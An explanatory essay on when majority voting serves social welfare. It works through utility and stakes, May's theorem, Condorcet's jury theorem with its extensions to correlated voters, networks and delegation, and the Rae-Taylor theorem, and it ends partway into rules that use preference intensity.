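# Democratic voting as collective intelligence: when do majority decisions serve social welfare?

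## What it means for a vote to serve social welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a method by which a group makes decisions that bind all its members, with some kind of equality among them at an essential stage of the process. This definition covers families, clubs and firms as well as states. The equality usually takes the form of one vote per person, and when there are two options, the one with more votes usually wins. Whether such decisions are good for the people who must live with them is a separate question, and the answer is not obvious.

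A hundred people must choose between A and B. Fifty-one slightly prefer A, and each would be 1 unit better off under A than under B. The other forty-nine strongly prefer B, and each would be 10 units better off under B. Everyone votes for their preferred option, so A wins by 51 votes to 49. A's supporters gain 51 units in total, whereas B's supporters would have gained 490 if B had won.

The units in the example measure utility, a number that represents how well off a person is under a given option. A person's stake in a decision is the difference between their utilities under the two options, so the stakes here are 1 and 10. Social welfare is how well off the members are taken together, and in its simplest form it is the sum of their utilities. Some authors treat a stake as strength of feeling. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) instead define it as how far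 the decision affects a person's interests, understood as human flourishing, so strong feelings alone do not give a voter a large stake. They also point out that stakes belong to pairs of options. Someone may have a large stake in the choice between A and B but almost none in the choice between B and C, and a single "medium" figure for all three options would misstate both.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns individual votes into one group decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* represents a vote for the first option as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. Majority rule adds the votes and picks the first option if the total is positive and the second if it is negative. In the example, the total is 51 − 49 = 2, so A wins. A weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by a number before adding. If the weights equal the stakes, the total becomes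 51 − 490 = −439, and B wins. Even three voters who must each take a side can produce eight combinations of votes. A rule can assign either option or a tie to each combination, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules. Majority rule is only one of these, so favouring it requires a reason.

### The plain sum and the prioritarian sum

Utilitarians judge a decision by the sum of utilities, which is what "social welfare" means without a qualifier. This sum does not depend on who receives the gains. The philosopher Derek Parfit contrasted this approach with the view that it also matters how well off the beneficiaries are. One version of that view, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to gains and losses among the badly off. Instead of u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, prioritarians add g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ), where g is an increasing, concave function. Because g rises less steeply at higher utilities, one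 more unit of utility counts for more when it goes to someone who has little.

Parfit illustrated the difference with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) puts numbers to. A parent with one healthy child and one sick child can move to a city, where the sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In the city, the healthy child's well-being would be 20 and the sick child's 10; in the suburb, they would be 25 and 9. The total is higher in the suburb, at 34 to 30. A prioritarian may favour the city, but only by giving fairly strong priority to the worse off. If g is the square root, the suburb still wins, by 8 to about 7.6. If g bends more sharply, as −1/u does, the city wins narrowly. Prioritarianism is thus a family of standards, which Adler and Norheim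 (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, describe as ranging from near-utilitarianism to near-absolute priority for the worst off, depending on the choice of g.

For a prioritarian, who gives more weight to gains for the worse off, the stakes alone do not determine which option is better. Suppose that the 51 supporters of A are destitute, with a utility of 0 under B and 1 under A, while the 49 supporters of B are comfortable, with 100 under A and 110 under B. The stakes are still 1 and 10, and the plain sum still favours B by 490 to 51. After a square-root transformation, each supporter of A gains 1 and each supporter of B only about 0.49, so A leads by 51 to about 24. If instead the supporters of B are destitute and move from 0 to 10, while the supporters of A are comfortable and move from 100 to 101, B leads by about 155 to 2.5, even though the votes and stakes are the same. Brighouse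 and Fleurbaey deal with this by measuring the stakes after the transformation, which lets a prioritarian use a weighted vote in the same way as a utilitarian.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

This arithmetic assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. Many economists have denied that it does, or that anyone could know. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, attributes the difficulty to the fact that people can observe their own satisfactions directly but other people's only through behaviour and report. Choices do reveal something about the intensity of one person's preferences. If someone who likes coffee best, tea second and water least would rather have tea for certain than toss a coin between coffee and water, then tea lies closer to coffee than to water on that person's own scale. But such choices don't fix the size of one person's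 unit against another's. If the utilities of the 49 were divided by twenty, each of them would choose exactly as before in every gamble, yet their combined stake would fall from 490 to 24.5 and A would have the larger total.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem on the limits of ranking-based rules shaped the field, held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. Lionel Robbins, the economist most closely associated with this scepticism, held the milder view that such comparisons are "more like judgments of value than judgments of verifiable fact". He agreed that economists should go on making assumptions about them and working out what follows, in a 1938 passage that opens the chapter *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (2012).

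Harsanyi replied that a comparison of utility between people can be fallible and still be meaningful. People already make such comparisons when they wonder which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. In Harsanyi's model, a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on the psychological traits that upbringing, experience and genes have produced, and the laws that connect these are the same for everybody. Nobody knows those laws well, so estimates will often be wrong, especially across cultures. Harsanyi conceded that some comparisons may be impossible, such as whether the admirers of a very esoteric art form enjoy it as much as they claim, but thought that few public decisions depend on them. The dispute is still open. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, examined more recent models for comparing the strength of preferences and concluded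 that, like one of Harsanyi's own models, they do not make it possible to compare strengths between people.

The difficulty of comparing welfare between people matters more for some decisions and standards than for others. A plain sum requires comparable differences in utility but not comparable levels. A prioritarian sum requires both, since it has to identify who is badly off. The definition of welfare also matters, because private feelings are harder to compare than health, income or other goods that outsiders can observe. Rough comparisons are sometimes enough. In the opening example, B would still have the larger total even if an observer had overstated the minority's stakes ninefold. If the stakes had been 1 and 1.1, such a rough comparison would have been little help in identifying the larger total.

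Ordinary ballots avoid the problem by collecting no information about strength of preference. A ranked ballot, on which voters put the options in order, shows that a voter prefers B to A but not by how much. If the stakes in the example were reversed, with 10 for each supporter of A and 1 for each supporter of B, sincere voters would cast the same ballots, but A would be by far the better choice. No rule that uses only those ballots can distinguish the two situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice treats this omission as defensible in elections, where rankings may be all that officials can realistically collect, but much less so when a planner is trying to work out which policy leaves people best off.

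### Two readings of a vote

So far we have treated each vote as a report of what the voter stands to gain, but Brennan and Pettit (1990), in *Unveiling the Vote*, distinguish two other ideals for voting. Under the preference ideal, a vote reflects the voter's overall ranking of the options, the one he or she would act on if free to choose for everybody. That ranking can include public concerns, but Brennan and Pettit expect private interests to dominate it. Under the judgement ideal, a vote expresses the voter's opinion about which option is best for all, without favoring the voter or the voter's associates. John Stuart Mill fully endorsed the judgement ideal and compared the voter's duty to a juror's.

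Economists often blur the difference between voting one's judgement of the common good and voting one's preference. In Brennan and Pettit's reconstruction, they reason that anyone who sincerely judges A to be better will be disposed to choose A, and that this disposition is a preference for A, so voting one's judgement is voting one's preference. The first step is wrong, because a judgement about the common good need not decide what a person would choose. A farmer may judge that a new road is best for the district and still, all things considered, want it kept away from the farm.

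Two people whose votes express different preferences need not think each other mistaken, but if their votes express different judgements about the same question, at least one of them must be wrong. We can treat votes as judgements even if some political questions have no complete objective answer. Brennan and Pettit require only that people can be wrong about some matters of public interest.

"The group decided well" therefore has two meanings. For preference votes, the usual utilitarian meaning is that the chosen option best satisfies the members' wants overall. The 51 voters in the example reported their interests accurately, and the loss arose because the rule counted small and large stakes equally. (A libertarian may defend preference voting without aiming at any total, arguing that when people cannot each choose for themselves, adding up what each would have chosen is the next best thing.)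 For judgement votes, a good decision is a correct one. Suppose the hundred people were voting on which option is best for all, and the plain sum is the right test of that. Then B is the correct answer and 51 voters got it wrong. Had everyone known the stakes, B would have won by 100 votes to none, because each voter would have weighed them before voting. Preference votes fail mainly when stakes are unequal, and judgement votes mainly when voters are ignorant or biased.

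Both are ideals, and actual votes may fit neither. Brennan and Pettit argue that the preference ideal is unlikely to hold in a large electorate. If a voter would be $12,000 better off under one candidate and had a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, which is a generous estimate, the financial reason to vote for that candidate would be worth one dollar. The wish to be able to tell friends truthfully that one voted for the poor could easily outweigh it. The argument rests on assumptions about motives, not on observed votes, but it does undercut treating an election result as a tally of interests.

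### In what sense a voting public is intelligent

A group of voters can be called a collective intelligence in the limited sense that voting combines information or wants scattered among many people into one choice. That choice can be better or worse than the ones the members would have made alone. Judgement votes combine evidence. Under certain conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. But if the members are more often wrong than right, the majority can be worse than any of them. Voters may also hold knowledge that specialists lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, the philosopher John Dewey argued that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problems are.

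A preference vote combines what people want, and a simple benchmark for how well it does so is to let one member, drawn at random, decide. If all hundred people have a stake of 1, majority rule brings gains of 51 units, slightly more than the average of 50.02 from a random member. With the stakes of the opening example, majority rule still brings 51, but a random member chooses B 49 times in 100, which raises the average gain to about 266. The vote does worse here, even though it uses far more information, because it counts the people on each side without measuring how much each of them stands to lose.

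### May's theorem

The classic procedural case for majority rule does not depend on its results. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) shows that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only aggregation rule that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes. It must treat voters alike, so that it makes no difference who cast which vote (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality). And it must respond positively to votes, so that when voters move towards an option, a win for that option stays a win and a tie becomes a win.

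The core of the proof can be shown with 51 votes for A and 49 for B. Suppose a rule met all four conditions but declared a tie or a win for B. If every vote is reversed, A has 49 votes and B has 51, and by neutrality the result must be a tie or a win for A. If two voters then switch from B to A, positive responsiveness means that A must win outright. But the count is again 51 to 49, so by anonymity the result must be the same as at the start, when A did not win. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can exist, and the same argument works for a majority of any size.

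Every other rule breaks at least one condition. A dictatorship breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the status quo breaks neutrality, but that may be reasonable when one side deserves the benefit of the doubt, as a defendant does in a criminal trial.

None of the four conditions involves utility, so the theorem singles out the rule that picks A in the opening example, whatever the stakes are. Anonymity also rules out giving more votes to people with more to lose, which would be the most direct remedy for the minority's loss. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this undermines equal respect when stakes are very unequal, because it gives people whom a decision barely affects power over people whom it affects deeply. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule serves political equality as a set of formal conditions defines it, but that those conditions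 miss the inequality faced by members of a persistent minority, a group that loses most votes because the same people vote together each time.

Neither objection rules out majority rule in all cases. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes in important general elections because they think citizens' stakes there are roughly comparable. This is an empirical claim, and May's theorem cannot be used to check it.

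## Theorems about majorities finding a correct answer

May's theorem supports majority rule on procedural grounds. An older theorem, published in 1785 by the French philosopher and mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, concerns the results of judgement votes. According to *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012), Laplace first proved it formally in 1812, and scholars then forgot it until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century.

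### Condorcet's jury theorem

An odd number of voters, n, choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability p of picking the correct option, called competence, and that p is above one half. He also assumed that voters are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right carries no information about whether another is. It follows that a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority decision, and that the probability of a correct decision approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

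The theorem applies only where the correct answer does not depend on how people vote, and philosophers dispute whether political questions have such answers. It also assumes that people vote sincerely, but even voters who all want a correct decision can have a strategic reason to vote against their own judgement.

The majority is right when at least (n + 1)/2 voters are right. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n, the probability of this is

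P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If three voters each have a competence of 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated 0.753 for 11 such voters and 0.979 for 101. This probability rises more slowly with group size when competence is barely above one half. At a competence of 0.51, it is 0.527 for 11 voters and 0.737 for 1,001. But Dietrich and Spiekermann calculated that it reaches about 0.99999999987 with 100,000 voters.

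To see why larger groups do better, suppose two newcomers join. They can change the result only if the existing group is split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. They are more likely to correct a wrong decision than to overturn a right one, by a ratio of p to 1 − p, where p is each voter's probability of being right. If p is 0.6, a lone voter is wrong with probability 0.4 and both newcomers are right with probability 0.36, so the chance that they correct a wrong decision is 0.144. The chance that they overturn a right decision is 0.6 × 0.16, or 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the increase in the probability of a correct decision, from 0.6 with one voter to 0.648 with three.

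The limit follows from the law of large numbers. As n grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, so if p is above one half, a correct majority becomes almost certain. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a random quantity is to fall far from its average, implies that the chance of a wrong majority is at most p(1 − p)/[n(p − ½)²]. For a competence of p = 0.6, this bound is 24/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

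When competence is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be correct. A group of 101 voters with a competence of 0.4 reaches the correct decision only about 2% of the time. At exactly one half, a group of any size does no better than a coin toss.

### Voters of unequal competence

When independent voters differ in competence, the probability that the majority is correct still approaches one as the group grows, as long as average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin. Many individual voters can be worse than a coin toss. The proof barely changes, because the share of correct votes in a large group is close to the average competence.

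An extreme case is called the "miracle of aggregation". If 901 of 1,001 voters toss a coin and the other 100 know the answer, the coin tosses nearly cancel out, the informed voters decide the outcome, and the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. This depends on the uninformed voters having no shared leaning. If 90% of voters share a misconception that makes each of them right only 44% of the time, and the other 10% know the answer, average competence falls to 0.496 and a very large electorate would almost always be wrong.

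The other conclusion, that larger groups do better, can fail even when everyone is better than chance. If two people with a competence of 0.6 join one person with a competence of 0.9, the majority is right with a probability of only 0.79. Adding more people at 0.6 eventually makes up the loss, since 51 such voters reach 0.93 without any expert. But if each new member is less competent than the last, accuracy may never recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes cases in which it falls steadily towards one half as the group grows. It also points out that a larger group need not have worse members if they are drawn at random from the population instead of recruited in order of competence.

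Unequal votes are another possible remedy. The weights that do best at finding a correct answer depend on voters' competence, not their stakes. The vote of someone with competence p should count in proportion to log[p/(1 − p)], so a voter with competence 0.9 counts for about five times as much as one with competence 0.6. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives an example with two experts at 0.9 and three weaker voters at 0.6. One expert alone is right with probability 0.9, and a simple majority of the five with probability 0.877. If each expert's vote counts three times as much as each weaker voter's, the probability rises to 0.927, because the weaker voters break the tie when the experts disagree. One awkward consequence of the formula is that anyone with competence below one half gets a negative weight, so officials would have to count that person's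 vote for the other side.

### The probability that a large electorate is reliable

Nobody can measure the competence of every voter on a current political question, and surveys of what voters know give only indirect evidence. Romaniega Sancho therefore treated the competences as unknown and calculated how likely they are to make majority decisions reliable in a large electorate. In the simplest version, each voter's competence is a separate random draw between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. This prior is unbiased in that it favours neither competence nor incompetence. Under this prior, the probability that Condorcet's limit holds is zero.

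This is a stronger claim than that Condorcet's premises are unlikely to hold, because his conclusion can be true even when his premises are false. It also does not follow merely from the fact that average competence in such an electorate tends to one half. If competence starts high and declines slowly enough from one voter to the next, the average can approach one half while the majority still becomes almost certain to be right.

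The majority's reliability depends on the electorate's surplus competence, the sum of p − ½ over all voters. Chance variation in the number of correct votes grows with the square root of n, so the surplus must grow faster than that to outweigh it. With unbiased random draws of competence, the surplus is a random walk, so its typical size grows only as the square root of n and its sign keeps changing. About a tenth of the voters have a competence above 0.9, but about a tenth are below 0.1 and offset them.

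Even a slight lean in the draws changes the answer. If they average above one half, Condorcet's limit holds with probability 1, and if they average below one half, a large majority is almost certain to be wrong. Romaniega Sancho concludes that anyone who invokes the theorem needs evidence that voters are competent.

That seems right, but the probability of zero is less damaging than it sounds, because it depends on an average competence of exactly one half and on each voter's competence being drawn separately. If all voters shared one unknown competence, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the probability would be one half. The calculation also assumes that votes are independent.

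Romaniega Sancho shows that weighting votes could lead almost any electorate in which some voters are better than chance to the correct answer. Every voter would have a weight of at least 1, and more competent voters would get more. The weights would have to vary enough, and the errors in measuring competence would have to be small enough. This would violate May's anonymity condition, and someone would have to decide how to measure competence.

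### Why secret ballots do not make votes independent

If Condorcet's premises held in a national referendum, a wrong result would be practically impossible. Dietrich and Spiekermann take this as a sign that one of the premises is false, and they think it is independence. A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but it does not remove the votes' common causes.

In their example, a government asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never speak to each other, but they read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and they rely on the same theories of how markets behave. If one of them wrongly predicts growth, that is a reason to suspect that the figures are misleading, and hence that the others will be wrong too. Shared influences other than evidence can also make their errors correlated,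 such as weather that gives everyone a headache.

A natural solution is to hold the common causes fixed. Once the figures, the theories and the weather are given, knowing that one economist is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. The conditional jury theorem uses this weaker form of independence and still concludes that the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows. But it requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong under every possible set of facts held fixed. In a criminal trial, if the only such fact is whether the defendant is guilty, each juror must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

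Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argued that the requirements of independence and competence conflict. Independence is plausible only if the facts held fixed include all the common causes of the jurors' votes. But with so many facts fixed, some combinations will be misleading, such as an honest-looking witness who is lying, and given those facts most jurors will probably be wrong. If fewer facts are held fixed, competence is plausible again, but the common causes left out make the votes dependent. The conflict comes from the kinds of decisions people actually face, not from a logical contradiction.

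A possible exception is a group whose members each produce fresh evidence, such as doctors who run separate tests on one patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even this case may not qualify, because something about the patient's body could distort every test. Voters in an election mostly interpret the same limited information, so the exception largely does not apply to them.

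When common causes influence voters, a majority can be less accurate than a single voter, even if each voter is right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann constructed a case in which half of all problems are easy and half are slightly misleading. Each voter has a 99% chance of being right on an easy problem and a 49% chance on a misleading one, or 74% overall. The majority in a group of 1,001 is right on almost every easy problem but on only about 26% of the misleading ones, or about 63% overall. As the group grows further, its accuracy falls toward 50%.

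### Larger groups that are better but fallible

Dietrich and Spiekermann replaced both premises. They require votes to be independent only given the problem, which they define as the correct answer together with all the common causes of the votes. Competence may vary from problem to problem, but for any amount e, a competence of ½ + e must be at least as probable as a competence of ½ − e. For instance, 0.6 must be at least as probable as 0.4. All voters still have the same competence on any given problem.

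From these premises they proved that accuracy rises with group size, as Condorcet thought, but only towards a ceiling. The ceiling is the probability that competence is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half. Large groups are therefore fallible unless voters are better than chance on every problem.

Suppose voters' shared evidence is sound in 80% of decisions and misleading in the other 20%. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 when the evidence is sound and 0.4 when it is misleading, so a single voter is right in 56% of decisions (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

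| Number of voters | Right when evidence is sound | Right when evidence is misleading | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 59% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Adding voters raises the majority's accuracy when the evidence is sound by exactly as much as it lowers it when the evidence is misleading, but sound evidence is four times as common. If votes were independent and each voter had a competence of 0.56, Condorcet's formula would give the majority about an 89% chance of being correct with 101 voters, rising towards 100% as more were added.

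The improvement from adding voters is an average over many decisions. When the evidence on a question is misleading, a larger electorate is more likely to choose wrongly than a smaller one, and voters usually cannot tell that the evidence is misleading. The theorem does not establish how common such questions are. The reliability of a large democracy therefore depends on how often the typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong, which is an empirical question.

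In Condorcet's model, a large enough group is almost always right if each member is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so education hardly matters. In the replacement model, education can raise the limit on a large group's accuracy, but only by making voters more likely to be right than wrong on problems where the reverse was true. If better schooling raised competence from 0.6 to 0.7 on problems where the evidence is already sound, a huge electorate would still be right 80% of the time. If it taught voters to see through half of the misleading cases, the electorate would be right 90% of the time.

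In Condorcet's framework, discussion before the vote threatens independence, because people who have heard the same arguments tend to make the same errors. The replacement framework already holds discussion fixed as one of the common causes, so discussion does not undermine independence, and the remaining question is whether it makes people more competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can usually be expected to, although groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader.

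The theorem can also be stated without a list of common causes. Krishna Ladha showed in 1993 how to treat voters as interchangeable, meaning that an observer considers any two groups of the same size equally likely to be the voters who are right. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, such votes behave as if they were independent given a single hidden number, the share of correct votes that an infinite electorate would cast. This number measures how easy the problem is. Dietrich and Spiekermann generalised Ladha's result by requiring only that the number be high at least as often as it is low.

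### How much correlation a majority can bear

Another group of theorems starts from the statistical dependence between votes and leaves its causes open. Let v be the variance of a single vote (scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong) and c the average covariance between two different voters. If all voters are equally competent, the variance of the share of correct votes is

v/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

Adding voters makes only the first term vanish. If c stays above zero, the share of correct votes continues to vary however large the electorate is, and may sometimes fall below one half.

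Marcus Pivato proved in 2017 that large electorates still find the correct answer when voters' errors are correlated, if the average covariance between those errors shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, explain that this condition allows voters to influence each other a good deal, provided the influence is mostly local. In a country of millions, the average covariance is tiny if each voter's errors are correlated with those of fifty friends and neighbours, but it does not shrink as the population grows if everyone watches the same broadcaster.

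Ladha found in 1992 that a majority can be right more often than the average voter even when votes are correlated, provided that voters are competent enough on average and their votes don't depend too much on each other overall. Negative correlation helps because voters then tend to make different mistakes, which offset each other.

In the simplest model of a common influence, which Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise follows their own judgement. Karge (2026) translated this model into standard statistical measures in *Bridging Dependence*. If the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is π², so copying the leader one time in ten produces a correlation of only 0.01.

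Small correlations of this kind can greatly reduce a majority's accuracy. Suppose that the leader and the voters all have competence 0.6. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly, which happens with probability (1 − π) × 0.6. This probability falls below one half once π exceeds one sixth, which agrees with Karge's general threshold for keeping Condorcet's limit. Beyond that point, a very large electorate is right exactly when the leader is right. Its accuracy is therefore 60%, the same as one person's, even when the correlation between any two votes is only 0.03.

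Voters' competence and the pairwise correlation between their votes do not together determine how accurate a majority will be, as Serguei Kaniovski pointed out in 2010. In the earlier example, with sound evidence in 80% of cases, each voter was right 56% of the time and the correlation between two votes is about 0.026. An opinion leader can produce the same two figures if everyone has a competence of 0.56 and copies the leader about 16% of the time. But the majority in a very large electorate is right 80% of the time in the first case and only 56% of the time in the second. Predicting an electorate's accuracy from a measured correlation would therefore also require some knowledge of where the correlation comes from.

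### Influence through networks and delegation

Braha and de Aguiar modelled voters who get all their information from other people. A few leaders never change their minds; for example, three might support the correct option and two oppose it. The other voters repeatedly consult a randomly chosen leader or ordinary voter and usually copy that person's current opinion. After a long time, they vote.

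If voters consult only the five leaders, each voter is independently right with probability 0.6, and the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the electorate grows, as *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) confirms for this benchmark. If voters also copy each other, each is still right with probability 0.6, but opinion drifts back and forth across the whole population. Braha and de Aguiar's formulas then give the majority in a very large electorate an accuracy of about 69%, which is better than a single voter's but far worse than the same voters would achieve without copying each other.

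Accuracy falls further if voters sometimes adopt the opposite of what they hear. If they do so 1% of the time, a typical member of an electorate of 1,001 is right about 52% of the time. Most of the people they consult are other voters, so the reversals erode the small advantage that comes from the leaders. As the electorate grows, the accuracy of both the individual and the majority falls to one half.

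The pattern of contact between voters also affects the majority's accuracy. In simulations, networks with a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than random networks, because the well-connected people acted as additional opinion leaders. Networks of mostly local ties did better than random ones. In all four types of network tested, the majority was more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than if voters had no contact. Voters in the model imitate each other without exchanging evidence or reasons, so these results don't cover discussion. The results also describe the long run, since the model needs on the order of n² updates to settle down with n voters, or about a thousand updates per voter in an electorate of 1,001.

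Delegation is a more deliberate way to follow someone else. Under liquid democracy, voters may vote themselves or delegate their vote to another person, who may pass it on again. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) show how delegating even to someone more competent can go wrong when public news arrives between the delegation and the vote.

In their first example, two kinds of news are equally likely. One voter is always right after the first kind but only 40% of the time after the second, which averages to 70%. Everybody else is right 60% of the time after either kind. If they all delegate to the voter with the higher average, the decision is right 70% of the time, but if everyone votes directly, a large electorate is almost always right.

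Delegating to people who are less competent on average can even help. Suppose that half the voters are steady, with a competence of 0.6 whatever the news, and the other half are volatile, with a competence of 0.3 after one kind of news and 1 after the other, which averages 0.65 if both kinds are equally likely. When everyone votes directly, the unfavourable news lowers the electorate's average competence to 0.45, so the majority in a large electorate is right only about half the time. If each volatile voter delegates to a different steady voter, accuracy tends to 1 as the electorate grows, because the volatile voters no longer all fail at once. Gilbert and colleagues propose a cautious rule of delegating only to someone who is clearly more competent under either kind of news, though there may be few such people.

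### More than two options

Many decisions involve more than two options, and a voter facing five of them may well be right less than half the time. List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting, in which each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. They still assumed that voters are independent and alike, but required only that each voter be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

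The proof that the correct option is the most likely winner pairs each result in which a wrong option wins with the result in which that option and the correct one swap vote counts. If the wrong option wins by 5 votes to 3, for example, the probability of that result is proportional to q⁵p³, where p is the chance that a voter picks the correct option and q the chance that they pick that wrong one. The probability of the swapped result is proportional to p⁵q³, which is larger because p is greater than q. Every win for a wrong option therefore corresponds to a more probable win for the correct one.

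Suppose each voter chooses among five options, picking the correct one with probability 0.3, three of the wrong ones with probability 0.2 each and the last with probability 0.1. The correct option wins outright with probability 0.36 among 11 voters, 0.81 among 101 and 0.98 among 301. Far more voters are needed when the correct option has only a small advantage. If each voter picks the correct one of three options with probability 0.34 and each wrong one with probability 0.33, the correct option wins with probability only 0.49 among 1,001 voters.

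List and Goodin also compared plurality with four rules that use full rankings, which they generated from the same probabilities. They concluded that the choice of rule makes little difference to accuracy. Most of their examples support this, but with 51 voters and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, plurality selects the correct option 67% of the time and the ranking rules between 74% and 78%.

Similar theorems cover grades and other ordered judgements, for which a group can adopt the median. Suppose each voter gives the correct grade with probability 0.4, a grade that is too low with probability 0.3 and a grade that is too high with probability 0.3. The high and low errors offset each other, so the median of a large group is almost certainly correct. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) extends this kind of result to any number of issues at once, but describes its assumptions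 as "very unrealistic".

Common causes limit both these extensions and the original theorem. If misleading news makes one wrong option more popular than the correct one in 20% of elections, plurality voting in a huge electorate will pick that wrong option in those elections, however many alternatives are on the ballot.

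## Theorems about majorities and total welfare between two options

Jury theorems concern judgement votes. With preference votes, majority rule can fail to maximise the sum of utilities, for example when 51 people with small stakes outvote 49 with large ones. Several theorems establish when majority rule does maximise this sum, and whether any workable rule could do better. They assume that people know which of two options is better for them.

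### Equal stakes: the Rae-Taylor theorem

In the 1960s the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule a committee member should want before knowing what the committee will vote on. Such a member can't choose a rule to favour one side, so they want the rule whose decisions are most likely to match their votes. Rae's answer was majority rule, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. If members vote independently, majority rule minimises the chance that a typical member supports a motion that fails or opposes one that passes.

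A later version of the theorem, which Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, set out, does not need independence. Let xᵢ be person i's vote, scored +1 or −1 as before, and let d be the group's decision on the same scale. The product d·xᵢ is +1 if person i gets their way and −1 otherwise. Summed over everyone, this is

d(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ),

the number of people who get their way minus the number who don't. The rule controls only d, so the sum is largest when d has the same sign as the total vote, and that is majority rule. If everyone has the same stake, majority rule therefore also maximises the sum of utilities. Since this is true for every combination of votes, it is true on average however likely each combination is.

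Other rules can leave everybody worse off than a coin toss would. Suppose each member of a large group independently favours a change with probability 0.6, and the change requires a two-thirds vote. Support will almost always be close to 60%, so the change fails and each person gets their way only about 40% of the time. Nakada and colleagues proved that, with an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only anonymous rule that always gives at least one person a better than even chance of getting their way, whatever the distribution of preferences.

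How much a voter gains from majority rule depends on the size of the group. Suppose that n is odd and that each person is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others. If the other n − 1 voters split evenly, the remaining voter is pivotal and gets their way for certain. Otherwise the others decide, and they are as likely to be on the voter's side as against it. The chance of agreeing with the outcome is therefore one half plus half the chance of being pivotal, or

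½ + C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2)/2ⁿ.

If people vote independently and are equally likely to favour either option, the probability that a given person gets their way under majority rule is 0.75 with three voters, about 0.54 with 101 and about 0.5004 with a million. Each person's expected gain over a coin toss is therefore a quarter of their stake in a group of three, but only 0.0004 of it in an electorate of a million. If all the stakes are 1, the total gain in that electorate is about 400 units. No rule does better, but each person in such a large electorate has little reason to care whether officials count the votes or toss a coin. The gain is larger when opinion leans one way. If each person favours A with probability 0.6, a large electorate almost always picks A, and each person gets their way about 60% of the time.

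### Why robust rules cannot use intensity

When stakes differ, a rule might ask people how much they care. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, worked out which rules could use the answers. In their model, nobody knows in advance which option they will prefer or how strongly, and the probabilities are the same for everyone and favour neither option. Each person then learns their own utility and reports it, and the rule picks an option, possibly by lottery. Nobody pays or receives money. Because everyone starts with the same prospects, any anonymous rule gives them all the same expected utility. The anonymous rule that is best for one person is therefore best for everyone, and finding it doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

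A rule is incentive-compatible if nobody expects to gain by misreporting when everyone else is truthful. Some rules meet this condition only if voters hold particular beliefs about each other. A robust (or dominant-strategy) rule makes truthful reporting the best choice whatever a voter believes about the others.

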